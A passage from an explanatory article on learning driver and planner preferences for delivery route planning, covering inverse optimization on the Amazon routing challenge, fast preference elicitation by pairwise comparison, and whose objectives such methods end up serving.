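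3. Lower the cost of each link that only the driver used, and raise the cost of each link that only the computed route used.
4. Repeat with the next past route.

In symbols, step 3 replaces the costs θ with max(0, θ − η(x̂ − x\*)), where x̂ has a 1 for each link on the driver's route and a 0 for every other link, x\* does the same for the computed route, and η sets the size of the change. During training, step 2 also artificially raises the costs of the driver's links and lowers the others, so the learned costs must give the driver's route a lower total than other routes by a clear margin.

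The contest scored each computed route by how much it differed from the driver's route, with 0 for a perfect match. The results below come from two sets of routes, so scores are only roughly comparable between sets.

| Method | Routes tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in random order | 1,107 | 0.9155 |
| Fastest route | 1,107 | 0.0703 |
| Fastest route that finishes each zone before the next | 1,107 | 0.0487 |
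| The same, with rules from zone codes and a similar past route | 1,107 | 0.0205 |
| Fastest route that follows the driver's actual order of zones | 1,107 | 0.0051 |
| Inverse optimization, general version | 3,072 | 0.0535 |
| Inverse optimization, tailored to routing | 3,072 | 0.0302 |

The score of 0.0302 would have placed second among the 48 finalists. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues still reached 0.0334 with a fifth of the training data. Both teams found that predicting the order of the zones was the hard part. Once a program has that order, little error remains (0.0051 in the table).

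It is less clear whose preferences these methods learned. Amazon's zones have codes such as A-2.1D, and drivers tended to visit them in a regular sequence of letters and numbers. Both teams greatly improved their scores by building this sequence into their methods, but drivers have no obvious reason to care about the numbering. Cook and colleagues point out that drivers start from a route that Amazon's software computes and then adjust it, so the overall pattern probably comes from the software and the local changes from the drivers. A program that imitates the drivers' routes may therefore mostly be recovering the objective of Amazon's software.

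The routes also contain little information about lateness. In the 1,107 test routes, drivers missed 647 delivery windows across more than 163,000 stops. Cook and colleagues computed routes that ignored the windows, and these missed at most 695. When they added a penalty for lateness, the misses fell to zero and the similarity score hardly changed. Because the windows so rarely force a choice between punctuality and a shorter route, even a perfect imitation of these drivers would reveal almost nothing about w.

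A good score also does not guarantee a good route. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the contest for leaving out route cost, one of the industry's main objectives. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), the organizers hoped that anticipating drivers' deviations would make routes safer and more efficient. That is plausible if the 12.9% extra travel time leads to easier parking and fewer failed deliveries, but the score does not test this.

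### Asking planners to compare routes

An aid can also ask planners which of two routes they prefer, but there are too many possible routes to list in advance. Even ten stops can be visited in 3.6 million orders. Older methods therefore solved a routing problem to produce each question, which could keep the planner waiting.

In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) prepare 10,000 rough routes before the interview and sort them into five groups, each containing routes with similar distance, duration, fuel use, driver familiarity and penalties for skipped stops. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of these five objectives and keep 25 estimates of the weights. For each question, the program picks two groups at random and takes from each the route that best combines a high average utility with disagreement among the 25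 estimates. It refits all the estimates after every answer, using a response model that allows for mistakes. Only the final recommendation requires solving the full routing problem.

| Problem with ten stops | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Questions until average regret falls below 10% | 66 | 20 |
| Average regret after 100 questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Users indifferent between the result and their best route | 75% | 100% |
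| Time to choose a question | 0.24 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

With 20 stops, the earlier method took 52 seconds to choose a question, and the new one took 0.004 seconds. With 100 stops, the earlier method timed out after five minutes.

The 20 users were simulated and unusually alike, because Defresne and colleagues drew their weights from a distribution that, with five objectives, keeps nearly every weight within a few hundredths of one-fifth. A program that weighted all five objectives equally and asked no questions would have been a useful comparison. In a second test, on configuring computers, the simulated users differed much more because most of their weights were zero. The new method then needed 50 questions, and 80% of users were satisfied after 100. Real participants in the heart transplant study needed about 40 comparisons, so 20 may be optimistic for a dispatcher with strong views.

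Weighted sums also miss conditional rules, such as "no more than 25 stops if the driver is new". *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) describes a method that learns weights on such logical conditions from pairwise comparisons.

### Whose objectives?

Firms, dispatchers, drivers and customers can want different things from the same plan. Suppose one plan gives two drivers shifts of 10 and 6 hours, and another gives each of them 8.5 hours. The balanced plan costs the firm one more hour of wages. The dispatcher may gladly accept that to avoid an argument, but the owner may not, and the driver with the short shift may have wanted to go home early. The method of Canoy and colleagues cannot represent fairness directly, because it adds up the costs of separate legs, and the total does not depend on how the legs are divided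 between drivers.

Learning from drivers' routes gives priority to drivers' preferences, even though nobody decided that it should. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) warns that drivers' changes can make good use of local knowledge but still use more of the firm's fuel and time, or disrupt the order in which workers packed the van. Customers have even less influence on such data, since their preferences appear only as delivery windows, which Amazon's drivers sometimes missed.

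The problem is most severe in disaster relief, where the people served neither choose the plan nor pay for it. In 2014, Erica Gralla, Jarrod Goentzel and Charles Fine measured how experienced humanitarian logisticians trade off the amount of aid delivered, its speed, its cost, and which goods and communities come first. The experts valued the amount most and cost least. They wanted to favour vulnerable communities and critical goods without excluding others.

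Planning software that minimizes cost would therefore optimize for the objective these experts cared about least. A weighted sum built from their answers is a clear improvement, and an agency can elicit the weights before a disaster, when there is time. But those weights reflect the logisticians' judgment, and families waiting for aid might care more about speed or about knowing when a delivery will come.

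### One set of weights, thousands of plans

The time elicitation takes is much less of an obstacle in logistics than in medicine. If 40 comparisons take half a minute each, a dispatcher needs 20 minutes. For a firm that plans ten routes a day for 250 days a year, repeating this every year would add only about half a second per route. Orders and traffic, by contrast, change every day, so the dynamics need constant attention.

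Information about the dynamics, such as traffic, can also be worth more than information about preferences. Suppose plan A is equally likely to make one or three deliveries late, depending on traffic, and w is equally likely to be 5 or 9. Plan A's average total is 100 + 2 × 7 = 114, so the aid should choose plan B at 112. Knowing the traffic in advance would save 5 km on days when only one delivery would be late, an average of 2.5 km. Knowing w would save 2 km if it were 5, an average of 1 km. The traffic forecast is therefore worth more on any one day, but the firm needs a new forecast each day and can keep using the same w. Learning w is well worth 20 minutes of somebody's time, and the firm can soon stop treating it as the main unknown.

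Preferences still delay deployment when a firm can't express them as a few stable weights. Canoy and colleagues describe the usual practice as formulating a custom routing problem for every company, and say that failing to capture the human side frustrates planners and drivers and makes them reluctant to use the software. The problem is greatest for small firms, which have fewer routes over which to spread the work of customization and fewer past plans to learn from. For a large firm with thousands of recorded routes, the harder task may be getting managers, drivers and customers to agree on the weights.
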